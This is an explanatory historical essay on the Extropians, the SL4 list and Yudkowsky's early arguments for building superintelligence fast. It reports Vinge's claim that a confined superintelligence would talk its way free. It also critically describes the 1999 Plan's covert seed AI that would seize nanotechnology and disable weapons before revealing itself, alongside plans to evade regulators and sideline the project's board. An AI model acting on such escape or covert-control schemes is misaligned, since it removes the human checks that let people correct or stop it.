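# From Extropians to the Singularity Institute: how the singularitarian movement divided over speeding up or slowing down AI

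## Who were the Extropians, and how did the SL4 list grow out of them?

The Extropians were a small, mostly libertarian group of technological optimists who argued, from the late 1980s on, that people should use science to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of the human body and mind. They were an early and unusually cheerful branch of transhumanism, the general name for that view. They published a magazine, held conferences and ran an email list. The list matters most to the history of AI because some of the people who later built the field of AI safety argued on it through the 1990s, alongside others who came to think that field was a mistake. In February 2000 one member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, opened a smaller list called SL4 for people who mainly wanted to talk about superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

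### The magazine, the institute and the list

The group's founder, Max More, is a philosopher born Max O'Connor in Bristol. He took a degree at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate at the University of Southern California, where he met a fellow graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. (Tom) Morrow. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, O'Connor chose his new surname as a reminder of his goal, "always to improve, never to be static".

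More and Bell published the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988, printing 50 copies. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes a wild mix of life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and alternative social systems. The email list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996, which absorbed the paper magazine a year later. In the early 1990s the two men also founded the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that More and Vita-More later described as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. More recalled in a comment on The Roots of Progress newsletter that two graduate students with no money had started it, well before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. The institute's board closed it in 2006.

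"Extropy" was coined as the opposite of entropy. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An Extropian was anyone who sought to increase it. Entropy is a precise quantity in thermodynamics, but people often use it as a metaphor for decay, and More's word reverses that metaphor. Nobody could measure extropy, and the word worked more as a slogan than as a concept in physics.

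### "Best do it so!"

The group's principles had a mnemonic, "Best do it so!", which stood for Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order (Krieger, Forste and colleagues, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*). Each of these grandly named principles corresponded to things that members did or argued for.

- Boundless Expansion was the refusal to accept a natural ceiling on how long people live or how far they spread. New subscribers to the list got a welcome text, which a post of October 1996 reproduces, with space colonisation and the perpetual improvement of life among its topics.
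- Self-Transformation began with "smart drugs" and new names and ended, in aspiration, with new bodies. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, sat in a suburban Los Angeles flat with a man called Jay Prime Positive and discussed what sort of body he would like after leaving his present one.
- Dynamic Optimism meant contempt for what McClellan called "eco-panic" and for talk of limits to growth. The group's reading list included *The Ultimate Resource* by the economist Julian Simon, who held that human ingenuity outruns scarcity.
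- Intelligent Technology was the means to all of this: artificial intelligence, cryonics and above all nanotechnology.
- Spontaneous Order is the economist's term for order that arises with no one in charge, as in a market or an ecosystem. It carried the group's politics.

The Extropians' politics were libertarian, though not every member shared them. McClellan reported that Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Their reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and *The Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman's case for a society without government. Krieger and colleagues used evolution to justify the outlook. Evolution needs variation and selection, and they argued that conservatives dislike variation, modern liberals dislike selection, and Extropians welcome both. This caricatures conservatives and liberals, but it explains why the group distrusted any authority that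 proposed to stop an experiment before it had failed. Some members applied the idea to software through "agoric computing", in which programs would trade processor time and storage with one another, on the theory that a central scheduler goes wrong in the same way as a planned economy.

Nanotechnology connected the parts of the Extropians' technical programme. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler had described machines that build things atom by atom, and two other Extropian hopes depended on them. One was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Freezing damages tissue, and only machines of molecular precision could plausibly repair it. "Being frozen is the second-worst thing that can happen to you," Krieger and colleagues wrote, the worst being to die without it. They reproduced a table by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a person who signs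 up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it doesn't, while a person who declines is dead either way. The table omits the main considerations in deciding whether to sign up, which are the price and the odds that cryonics works.

The other hope was uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer. Molecular tools of a kind that still does not exist would map the brain's connections finely enough to simulate them, or replace neurons one at a time with tiny computers so that the person never lost consciousness. The uploaded mind might then run hundreds or thousands of times faster than before. The same FAQ said working nanotechnology could be as little as ten years away, with a personal guess of 20 or 25.

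### Vinge's Singularity

One idea on the list, the singularity, came to dominate the rest. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper he gave at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

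He saw four routes to the event. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large computer networks and their users might together "wake up"; people might become so closely linked to machines that the pair counted as superhuman; or advances in biology might improve the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued that an intelligence greater than ours would bring a sudden break. Animals solve new problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, which tests solutions in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater intelligence would test them faster still, and it could work on making an even greater intelligence, so each round should come sooner than the last. Vinge called this point the Singularity, where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality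 rules".

Vinge thought the Singularity could be dangerous. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same runaway growth in machine intelligence in the 1960s. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two safeguards and rejected both. He argued that confinement would fail because a machine that thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that set it free. He thought building rules into its mind would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour the unrestricted version. He said the aftermath could be "pretty bad", and listed the physical extinction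 of the human race as a possibility, though perhaps not the scariest one.

He also thought that nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, and he suggested more work on joining humans to computers, which he considered easier than pure AI. The movement took the word "Singularity" from this paper, which argued both that the Singularity may kill everyone and that a ban would be futile.

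The Extropians' account was milder. Krieger and colleagues defined the Singularity as the period when technological progress is fastest, before physical limits slow it, and treated Vinge's "horizon" as a separate idea. They also estimated a date. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. A desktop computer of 1998 managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. The cost of hiring one engineer would buy a hundred of these computers, but a brain was still about 50,000 times faster than all of them combined. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings close the gap in 32 years, around 2030. The most common guess on the list was 2035. This estimate assumes that computers lack only raw speed, but Vinge had warned that the software would probably be the harder part.

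### The argument of September 1998

For two weeks that September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued on the list over what Vinge had claimed and whether it was true. Robin Hanson, an economist then on a fellowship at Berkeley, had tried to organise the debate around Vinge's version of the Singularity. He complained that everyone could see big, fast change coming but few agreed on what it was. In a surviving selection of fifteen posts, members disagreed about how sudden the Singularity would be and how much anyone could know about it beforehand.

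Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he had two objections from history. Growth had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed. And over the last century computers had become vastly faster without much increase in growth. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking to show up, and that once they made up most of it, problem-solving could grow in proportion. Hanson granted that this was plausible. But it gave a doubling every two years or so, he said, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. (The world economy has lately taken something like twenty years to double, so even the sceptic was entertaining a very strange future.)

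Yudkowsky had a steeper curve. Suppose that researchers need two years to double the speed of computers, and suppose that the researchers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the series reaches its limit and computing power is, in theory, infinite. Hanson called this the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth that he had seen, but he disputed its main assumption, that the rate of improvement scales with the amount of thinking applied. The human population had tripled since 1930, and hardware improvement had not sped up to match. He also questioned whether doubling the industry's research staff the next year would halve the doubling time.

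Yudkowsky gave up the model but kept its conclusion. He answered that the calculation illustrated positive feedback and was too pessimistic as a forecast, since it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought as opposed to its speed. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he could build a mind of superhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it." He left Hanson's question about how research effort turns into progress largely unanswered.

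Damien Sullivan, another member, took a position between them. He pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and that this feedback loop had produced steady exponential growth. He wrote, "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

Vinge held that superhuman minds would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Finney thought people might still predict some simple things about posthumans, perhaps from basic principles of selection and evolution, as Hanson hoped to do. Posthumans were often said to be as far above humans as humans are above insects, but Finney's view was that even insects predict humans well in the few respects that concern them. A butterfly that avoids large animals, for example, has a crude but useful model of a person with a net. Michael Lorrey called the Singularity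 a horizon that recedes as the observer improves, so that no one ever reaches it. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone who was becoming more than human. He still preferred the word "Singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee, or goldfish, to human, and doubted that someone who went through it would remain the same person.

In the exchange, Vinge ranked a "very hard takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, as the most likely outcome. His second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of the software. Hanson, exasperated, concluded that Vinge seemed to use "singularity" to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans arrive, and that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions about timing.

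These posts hardly mention danger, although Vinge had raised extinction five years earlier. The closest they come is a joke by Mitchell Porter, who settled the open questions by flipping a coin and reported that a superintelligence would not uplift humans, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain". Fifteen selected posts can't represent the whole list, and other threads did touch on how to survive the event. But the group's ablest members chose to argue about its speed and knowability.

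### Who was actually there

Popular accounts of the Extropians often list impressive members, with names copied from one account to the next. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by someone who was on the lists from the late 1990s, names such members but also says, "I'm not sure who was on the list and who wasn't." The evidence of membership varies in quality for the six people who matter most to the later story.

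- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to help found the Singularity Institute, posted constantly and under his own name. At the turn of 2000 his signature in Yudkowsky, in *This magic millennium*, included the lines "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity".
- Robin Hanson, the economist, later argued with Yudkowsky at length over how fast AI would take off. His posts are in the 1998 set.
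- Hal Finney, also in the 1998 set, became one of the first users of Bitcoin. More's comment that Finney and other Extropians created it goes beyond the evidence, since nobody has established who did.
- Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, has no post in the set. Vinge replied to him during the debate, however, and Hanson mentioned his analysis of nanotechnology and uploading. More also names him as a participant.
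- Wei Dai designed b-money, a scheme that Dai describes as a way for untraceable digital pseudonyms to pay one another and enforce contracts, and later wrote on decision theory and AI safety. He took part in both lists and hosts archives of both.
- Eric Drexler was everywhere on the list as an authority. He gave the Extropians some dated forecasts in 1995, but in the 1998 debate he figures only in other people's posts, and Hanson remarked that he had never, to his knowledge, publicly defended his views on timing. It seems safer to call him an influence than a regular.

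Some of the lists also include Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A dated message from him would be better evidence that he took part than his name on another list.

### Shock levels and the new list

Yudkowsky named his SL4 list after the top level of a scale he had devised for how people react to future technology. Level 0 is someone at ease with the technology already around them, and Level 4 takes in superintelligence and the Singularity. In a reply headed *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that he had meant the scale to record what no longer shocks a person, though people often misread it as a measure of knowledge or enthusiasm. Someone at Level 2, for example, can think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair".

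The scale was also useful in argument. *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology group Drexler had co-founded, told readers they had probably found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones flaky. According to the memoir, most people cannot think coherently about technology too many levels above what they know. On a mixed list, then, every discussion of superintelligence would keep returning to whether it was possible, while a list whose members were all at Level 4 could take that possibility as given.

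The Extropians list was very mixed in quality. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a list of his that was earlier and narrower than SL4, Yudkowsky (1999) described Extropians at its best as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also passed on three standing complaints: too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. Others were dissatisfied too. In *Singularity mailing list*, a thread from September 1998, members were already setting up their own lists, one on the nature of superintelligence and another on practical ways to prepare for the Singularity or survive it. On 5 February 2000, Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, asked whether there was a moderated or filtered version of Extropians, as he wanted one without the "area 51 debutantes", among others. Nothing links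 his question to SL4, which opened that same month. A reply from Greg A (2000), the head of a small technology company, shows that people were writing to SL4's address by 12 March.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". The Extropians had rules too, but their welcome text assured newcomers that the group did not like rules for their own sake. When More introduced an approval step for new subscribers in November 2000, to keep out troublemakers, Yudkowsky (2000), writing on the Extropians list, predicted that it would kill the list. He thought the list needed moderators "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have". The Extropians' belief in spontaneous order perhaps made such moderators hard to find among them.

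The new list was an offshoot of Extropians, and Yudkowsky stayed on the older list. His first reason, given in the same post, was that it was the main rendezvous point for futurists. The Extropy Institute lent SL4 its chat server for the list's first live discussion in 2002. SL4's chat page later described the two groups as unaffiliated, but with "considerable overlap" in who turned up.

The memoir describes artificial general intelligence as the big subject on SL4, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default, with Yudkowsky arguing that it would be dangerous. That may well be right for the list's later years, but it is less certain for the beginning, because only ten months before SL4 opened Yudkowsky had been recruiting people to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible".

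## Why did the first Singularitarians want superintelligence as fast as possible?

The first Singularitarians wanted superintelligence quickly because they expected something worse if they waited. Yudkowsky, who wrote the group's main texts, thought that nanotechnology might arrive by about 2010 and would probably lead to a war that could kill everyone. He believed the only lasting way to avoid this was to build a mind smarter than any human first. He also thought that such a mind could save people who were dying every day, that bans would push research into worse hands, and that no human could judge what is ultimately worth doing.

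*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from someone who predicts a singularity to someone who thinks that the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". Yudkowsky roughly rated this work at 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for planning and creating them. A Singularitarian also had to accept for himself whatever fate he expected for everyone else. This rule excluded anyone who hoped to be the first uploaded mind and leave the rest of humanity behind, but allowed for someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity, provided that he expected to die too.

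The Principles are dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving copy is a revision of 19 April 2001. The longer accompanying strategy document survives in a version last changed six days later. The passages about "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people as it grows, look like additions, and so do the notes about the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit he helped to found in July 2000. The case for speed does not depend on them. Yudkowsky used the phrase "as fast as possible" when recruiting for his first Singularitarian list in 1999, and he kept it in the 2001 revision.

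### When computers do the research

The best-known statement of the case is Yudkowsky's short essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Yudkowsky (2001) began version 1.2.5, dated May of that year, by asking what happens when "computer-based AIs are doing the research". In the next lines, which Papworth (2005) copied on to her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the familiar rule that computing speed doubles every two years becomes a doubling every two years "of work", and then every two subjective years. He had given Hanson the same calculation in 1998, with doublings that take 24 months, then 12, then 6 and so on, for a total of 48 months. The first five doublings take 46½ months, and the infinitely many that follow fit into the last six weeks.

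Even if each doubling of computer speed made research only 10 per cent faster, the series would still come to an end, after 264 months, or 22 years. But the sum assumes that research does not get harder as it goes. If every doubling took twice as much work as the last, researchers who thought twice as fast would still need 24 months each time, and computing would grow at the same steady pace as before. Hanson raised doubts of this kind in 1998.

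Others doubted the premise that computer power doubles every two years. When Yudkowsky stated it on the Extropians list in November 1996, Eugene Leitl replied flatly that it was not true. He said that memory speeds were hardly rising and that progress would now come in jumps. There would be one jump when massively parallel machines became mainstream, then a long wait for nanotechnology. Computers kept getting much faster for years afterwards, so his prediction was premature at best.

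A better objection is that faster computers are not the same as smarter ones. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, compared some three decades of computer chess with the hardware behind it. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but playing strength rose only linearly on the Elo scale. This is some evidence of diminishing returns, though it depends partly on the choice of scale. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 per cent of the time at any level of play, so a linear rise multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. The chess programs also did not design their successors, whereas the argument is about machines that do.

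Yudkowsky also made a more careful version of the argument that relied little on clock speeds. Max More, the founder of the Extropians, had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that something drastically smarter would follow immediately. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection so far and answered it by relating three quantities. Power is the hardware available to an AI, efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence includes the ability to improve its own code and so its efficiency.

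The loop of self-improvement can level off or continue without limit. To simplify Yudkowsky's account, suppose that each unit of added intelligence lets the AI find improvements worth another *k* units. The total gain from one initial unit is then 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is ½, the gains add up to two units and the AI stops improving, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and he called the stage where that begins the "Transcend Point".

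Yudkowsky expected an AI to get stuck at the stage where it could tune its code but did not yet understand its own architecture. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that he greatly admired, had stuck at about that stage because it could not program itself for new domains. Once an AI got past it, he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would carry the AI through the human level without a pause. A machine with human understanding would also keep a machine's advantages. It could examine a million chess moves while wondering where to put its queen, and perceive a program directly, as the visual cortex lets people perceive shapes.

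Yudkowsky himself raised the obvious counter-evidence. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and perhaps that is where minds in general stop improving. He replied that human brains do not design their own wiring. A much cruder process, directed by the genes, does that, so the human level is little evidence of where a mind that rewrites itself would stop. This is a good reply, but it only removes a reason to expect a ceiling. Nobody had measured anything like *k*. Yudkowsky called the whole essay a series of educated guesses, repeated that More "could be right", and thought that an AI could stay at the human level for up to ten years.

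### The race against nanotechnology

A sudden leap to superintelligence is at least as much a reason for care as for haste. Yudkowsky got his deadline from nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he dated each future technology by "Current Rate No Singularity", which meant when the world would get it if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies had come into play.

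| Technology | Expected date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for rationality | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
| Headbands joining minds to computers | 2020 |
| People with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 |

On these figures, nanotechnology would arrive ten years before AI and thirty years before uploading. He considered uploading hopeless as a rescue, but he thought that money and programmers could speed up AI enough to close the ten-year gap, because software is comparatively easy to invest in. He therefore aimed for a self-improving AI by 2010, "with 2005 being preferable".

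Yudkowsky presented his dates as guesses. Drexler had told *Wired* in 1995 that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. Yudkowsky turned this into a range, giving nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020 and an even chance of arriving by 2012. He then moved the midpoint earlier after reports of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments. He gave hardly any reasons for the AI date.

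He was just as open about the war. He expected powerful organisations to race for military nanotechnology and to use it at once for blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside them tried to seize it. He thought the world had survived the Cold War because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, which nanoweapons lack. But he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos", and he could not find out what stages the technology would go through or how long it would take to write software for it. This is thin support for the central premise of a plan to transform the world within ten years.

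Neither molecular assemblers nor the war had come by the end of 2010, and the assemblers still do not exist. The strongest reason for haste therefore rested on a mistake about engineering. Yudkowsky argued, reasonably, that a fair chance of extinction justified a rush even if the date was uncertain. But the rush carried a comparable risk of its own, which weakens this defence.

In the Principles, Yudkowsky described the race more generally: "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence." People could choose only which came first, and he preferred the superintelligence because intelligence "can have conscience". He thought any species that survived would eventually build one. Within a thousand years, he argued, somebody would tinker with brains or write an AI despite any safeguards, and within a million years evolution would produce a superintelligence on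 its own. This is a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, but it is a reason to want it by 2005 only if the superweapon is close, so the argument also depends on the dates for nanotechnology.

The two options are also hard to separate, because in the Plan the new superintelligence starts by building advanced nanotechnology, within a few weeks at most. Winning the race would therefore give the AI control of the superweapon without postponing it, which would be an improvement only if the AI had the conscience that intelligence "can" have. Yudkowsky also noticed that if superintelligence normally rescues a species, some earlier species ought to have spread through the galaxy by now. He admitted that he could think of no outcome, good or bad, that was consistent with the apparent absence of alien civilizations.

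### Ten years to a seed AI

In the Plan, Yudkowsky recorded that he saw the whole path to the Singularity before dawn on 28 April 1999. He also discussed tax status, grant proposals and whether the founders needed a secretary. The goal was a "seed AI", which would start below human level and improve its own design until it surpassed humans. He did not think any single project could pay for one, and wrote, "A private effort probably won't be enough." He thought it would take an industry, which he planned to start the way a few shared standards had started the web.

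He planned to start with Flare, a programming language in which programs and data share one format that software can easily annotate. Alongside Flare, he wanted to build Aicore, a free, open-source framework for AI, to which programmers would add a module for each subject they cared about, such as chess or cash flow. Companies would adopt Aicore to save money, at first by using it to find bugs and make software cheaper to write. Volunteers would improve it because it was interesting, and every improvement would bring it closer to understanding programs, including its own. Once it could rewrite any program as efficiently as a human expert, a final and much harder project called Elisson would turn it into a true seed AI.

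He expected to release the first version of Flare within a year of starting and to have a real user base for Aicore after four years, which left six years for everything else. He conceded that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". He thought the work would take about $100,000 to start and between $100 million and $1 billion to finish. At the time of writing, Flare had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and Aicore was an idea.

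Yudkowsky wanted the final step to be quiet. The institute would rent the best supercomputer it could get for a few days, for perhaps a couple of million dollars, and run Elisson on it. He suggested having a small nanotechnology laboratory ready in the basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The AI would use these to develop full molecular nanotechnology in between a few hours and two weeks. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed across the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and only then would the Singularity "reveal itself". The deaths of 150,000 people a day would stop. Yudkowsky understandably saw this as a rescue, but a small private group would also have given its AI control over the world's weapons before almost anyone knew the AI existed.

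He expected some people to object and planned for it. He thought Singularitarians should oppose attempts to regulate AI and be ready to "evade those regulations if they are successful". He considered a complete ban in the United States unlikely, but he wanted the project to keep copies of its work in several countries and be able to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a ban came anyway, contributors could go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, largely because it would be a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

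He also worried about the project's own directors. His "nightmare scenario" was a board that had liked the sound of the Singularity but, once it had a working seed AI, lost its nerve or demanded unworkable rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He wanted contracts that let the engineers leave and take the code with them. When asked who should decide how to program the last AI, he answered "Well, me, of course", and then, more seriously, whoever understood the AI best. He rejected a vote, whether among Singularitarians or the whole planet, because he thought these were engineering questions and that making them political would invite every government and television commentator to interfere.

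Some of this is ordinary impatience with committees. But a nervous board, a regulator and an alarmed public are also the main checks on a dangerous project. Yudkowsky was trying to remove all three checks in advance, at a time when he thought failure would come mostly from stopping.

### Choosing between two futures

The Plan also contains a rule for making such choices, which Yudkowsky called "navigation". The person choosing lists the possible futures, assigns each a value, and estimates how probable each would be under each action. They then multiply each future's probability by its value, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's example, action A1 leads to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent and to nanowar with 30 per cent, while for A2 the probabilities are 45 and 20 per cent.

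The answer depends on how much each outcome is worth, which the example doesn't specify. If, for illustration, the Singularity is worth 1, nanowar is worth *v*, and every future with neither is worth 0, then A1 is worth 0.50 + 0.30*v* and A2 is worth 0.45 + 0.20*v*.

| Illustrative value of nanowar | A1 | A2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A1 |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | Neither |
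| −1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | A2 |

Someone who thinks a nanowar would be no worse than having neither a nanowar nor a Singularity should choose A1. Someone who thinks a nanowar would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good should choose A2, even though A2 makes the Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky would presumably have chosen A2, since his first rule of navigation was "Don't toast the planet".

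His other beliefs favour A2 even more strongly. His probabilities leave a 20 per cent chance under A1, and 35 per cent under A2, that neither war nor the Singularity happens, but he did not believe that such a future could last. Life as we know it "ends either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds", he wrote. If the undecided futures eventually divide between those two endings in the same proportions as the decided ones, A1 leads to the Singularity 62.5 per cent of the time (50 out of 80) and A2 about 69 per cent (45 out of 65). A2 is then the better choice for anyone who values the Singularity above war.

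So the rule favours whichever action most improves the odds of the better ending, fast or slow. A slower action can do that if it holds back war more than it holds back success. Yudkowsky favoured haste because he thought delay would make war with these weapons more likely. He also warned against using the method when small changes in the assumptions reverse its result, as they do here, and he said he had never done the arithmetic.

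A bigger gap in the example is that it treats the Singularity as a single outcome with a single value. He did this deliberately, because he did not think that humanity could "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". If some kinds are as bad as nanowar, the first thing to know about A1 and A2 is how likely each is to lead to a good Singularity or a bad one, and the example leaves out those probabilities.

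### Why not wait?

The most personal argument in the Principles is that delay would let people die. Yudkowsky wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay that way. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. If a superintelligence really would end ageing and disease, this argument is hard to dismiss, and attributing it to a young man's fear of death overlooks how many people die. But these deaths are a reason to hurry only if the Singularity goes well, and later writers would weigh them against the risk that everyone would die.

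Yudkowsky answered in 2000 that delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". Much of the later dispute was over whether this is true. If a later generation would face the same gamble at the same odds, waiting only means that more people die in the meantime, but if people can use the time to learn how to give an AI good goals, waiting improves the odds. Yudkowsky did plan some work on this, and wanted Aicore to have a goal system with "almost all the precautions we'd want in a real AI" by its third version. But he treated it as one more item on the engineering schedule, and nowhere considered that it might take longer than all the others combined.

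His next argument was that bans would backfire, because the coercion needed for any significant delay would drive the key technologies into secret projects, probably run by "rogue states or terrorists". He compared this to the Second World War, when a refusal to develop nuclear weapons might have given victory to Hitler, or later to Stalin. He wrote that when ultratechnology is outlawed, "only outlaws will have ultratechnology". This argument is stronger if a small group can build the technology, since a small group could then break the ban. Yet the Plan assumed that a seed AI needed a worldwide industry behind it, which a terrorist cell would not have. In a note added after July 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that a private team might manage with far fewer resources and that the institute did not plan to develop its AI by an open-source method. That makes secret projects a more realistic worry, including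 one run by his own institute.

The nuclear comparison also conflicts with the original open-source plan. Yudkowsky was "fully in favor" of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and objected only to stopping their development. The same position on AI would mean letting some people build it while keeping it from others, but the plan would have given the framework to everybody. He was not worried about careless imitators because he thought, though he offered no evidence, that anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help was bright enough to steer it sensibly.

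The fullest case against restriction is the Principle of Nonsuppression, and what makes it striking is that it protected the technology he feared most. He believed that nanotechnology would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war", and he still spoke out against banning or regulating it. Besides the argument from rogue states, he gave these reasons:

- Technophobia spreads. A politician who learned enough to regulate nanotechnology would want to regulate AI as well. "Push for the Nanotechnology Safety Act and you'll get the Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill." He compared it to dropping a match in a fireworks factory.
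- Technologists face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side gains by attacking the other but both lose if both attack. For everyone who thought that AI would save the world and nanotechnology would destroy it, there was probably someone who thought the reverse. If each sabotaged the other, the future would pass to people with less foresight than either.
- He might be wrong. Perhaps AI would need hardware that only nanotechnology could supply. Suppressing technologies was like trying to steer a car "by shooting out the tires".

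The point about error is the best of these, and it is a good reason for humility about which technologies to stop. It also applies to the decision to start one that nobody can stop afterwards. The prisoner's dilemma explains why members of a small movement should not fight each other, but it has little bearing on whether a government should act. The slippery slope is a prediction about politics, and he gave no example to support it. Legislators sometimes overreach, but they also regulate aircraft without regulating bicycles. He acknowledged that the principle came from the movement's anarcho-capitalist and libertarian background, and added that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument". He allowed one exception, borrowed from the same tradition, for acting against anyone who deliberately moved against your project.

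In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, publicly argued the opposite, calling on people to relinquish technologies that were too dangerous to develop. Joy shared Yudkowsky's fear that the new technologies could end the human race, and he was not the kind of technophobe that the Principles mock. They disagreed about whether people could collectively give up a technology. One of the rules of navigation was to assume that at least one member of any large group will do the thing you are afraid of. If so, relinquishment fails, because somebody will always refuse. In the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, a later and much longer work, Yudkowsky put a minus sign after "Relinquishment" and a plus sign after "Selective Support".

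The rule is a serious objection to both Joy and the Plan. If many groups could build a superintelligence, then by the same reasoning at least one would do it carelessly, and spreading the tools would make this happen sooner. The objection doesn't apply to the Plan only if the first superintelligence is good and prevents all the others.

### A mind that would know better

It took a sense of purpose as well as a fear of nanotechnology to produce the singularitarian movement. Yudkowsky thought that creating a greater mind was humanity's purpose, or at least the best available guess at it. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote, "Our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors." He argued that only knowledge and culture separate an internet executive from a hunter-gatherer, since the human brain has not changed for fifty thousand years, but that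 people would be able to change it within a couple of decades. Whatever the ultimate ends of existence, he wrote, "we might live to see them."

In the Principles, Yudkowsky observed that a Neanderthal could not have followed his arguments, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. He saw no reason to think that this process had finished, and presumed that at least one more argument, as deep as any he knew, would overturn his views about what matters. The sensible course, he reasoned, was to create a mind able to find it. He called this "the ultimate reason I'm a Singularitarian".

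In his 1998 essay, Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to the possibility that a superintelligence would discover that nothing matters, but said that he did not worry about it because it cancels out of the decision. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that no goal has any value. In that case every action has zero value, so only the remaining 10 per cent can favour one action over another. This argument is correct, and it means that someone unsure whether life has meaning should act as if it does. But it does not justify setting aside the values he already has reason to hold, such as not killing six billion people, while he waits for better ones.

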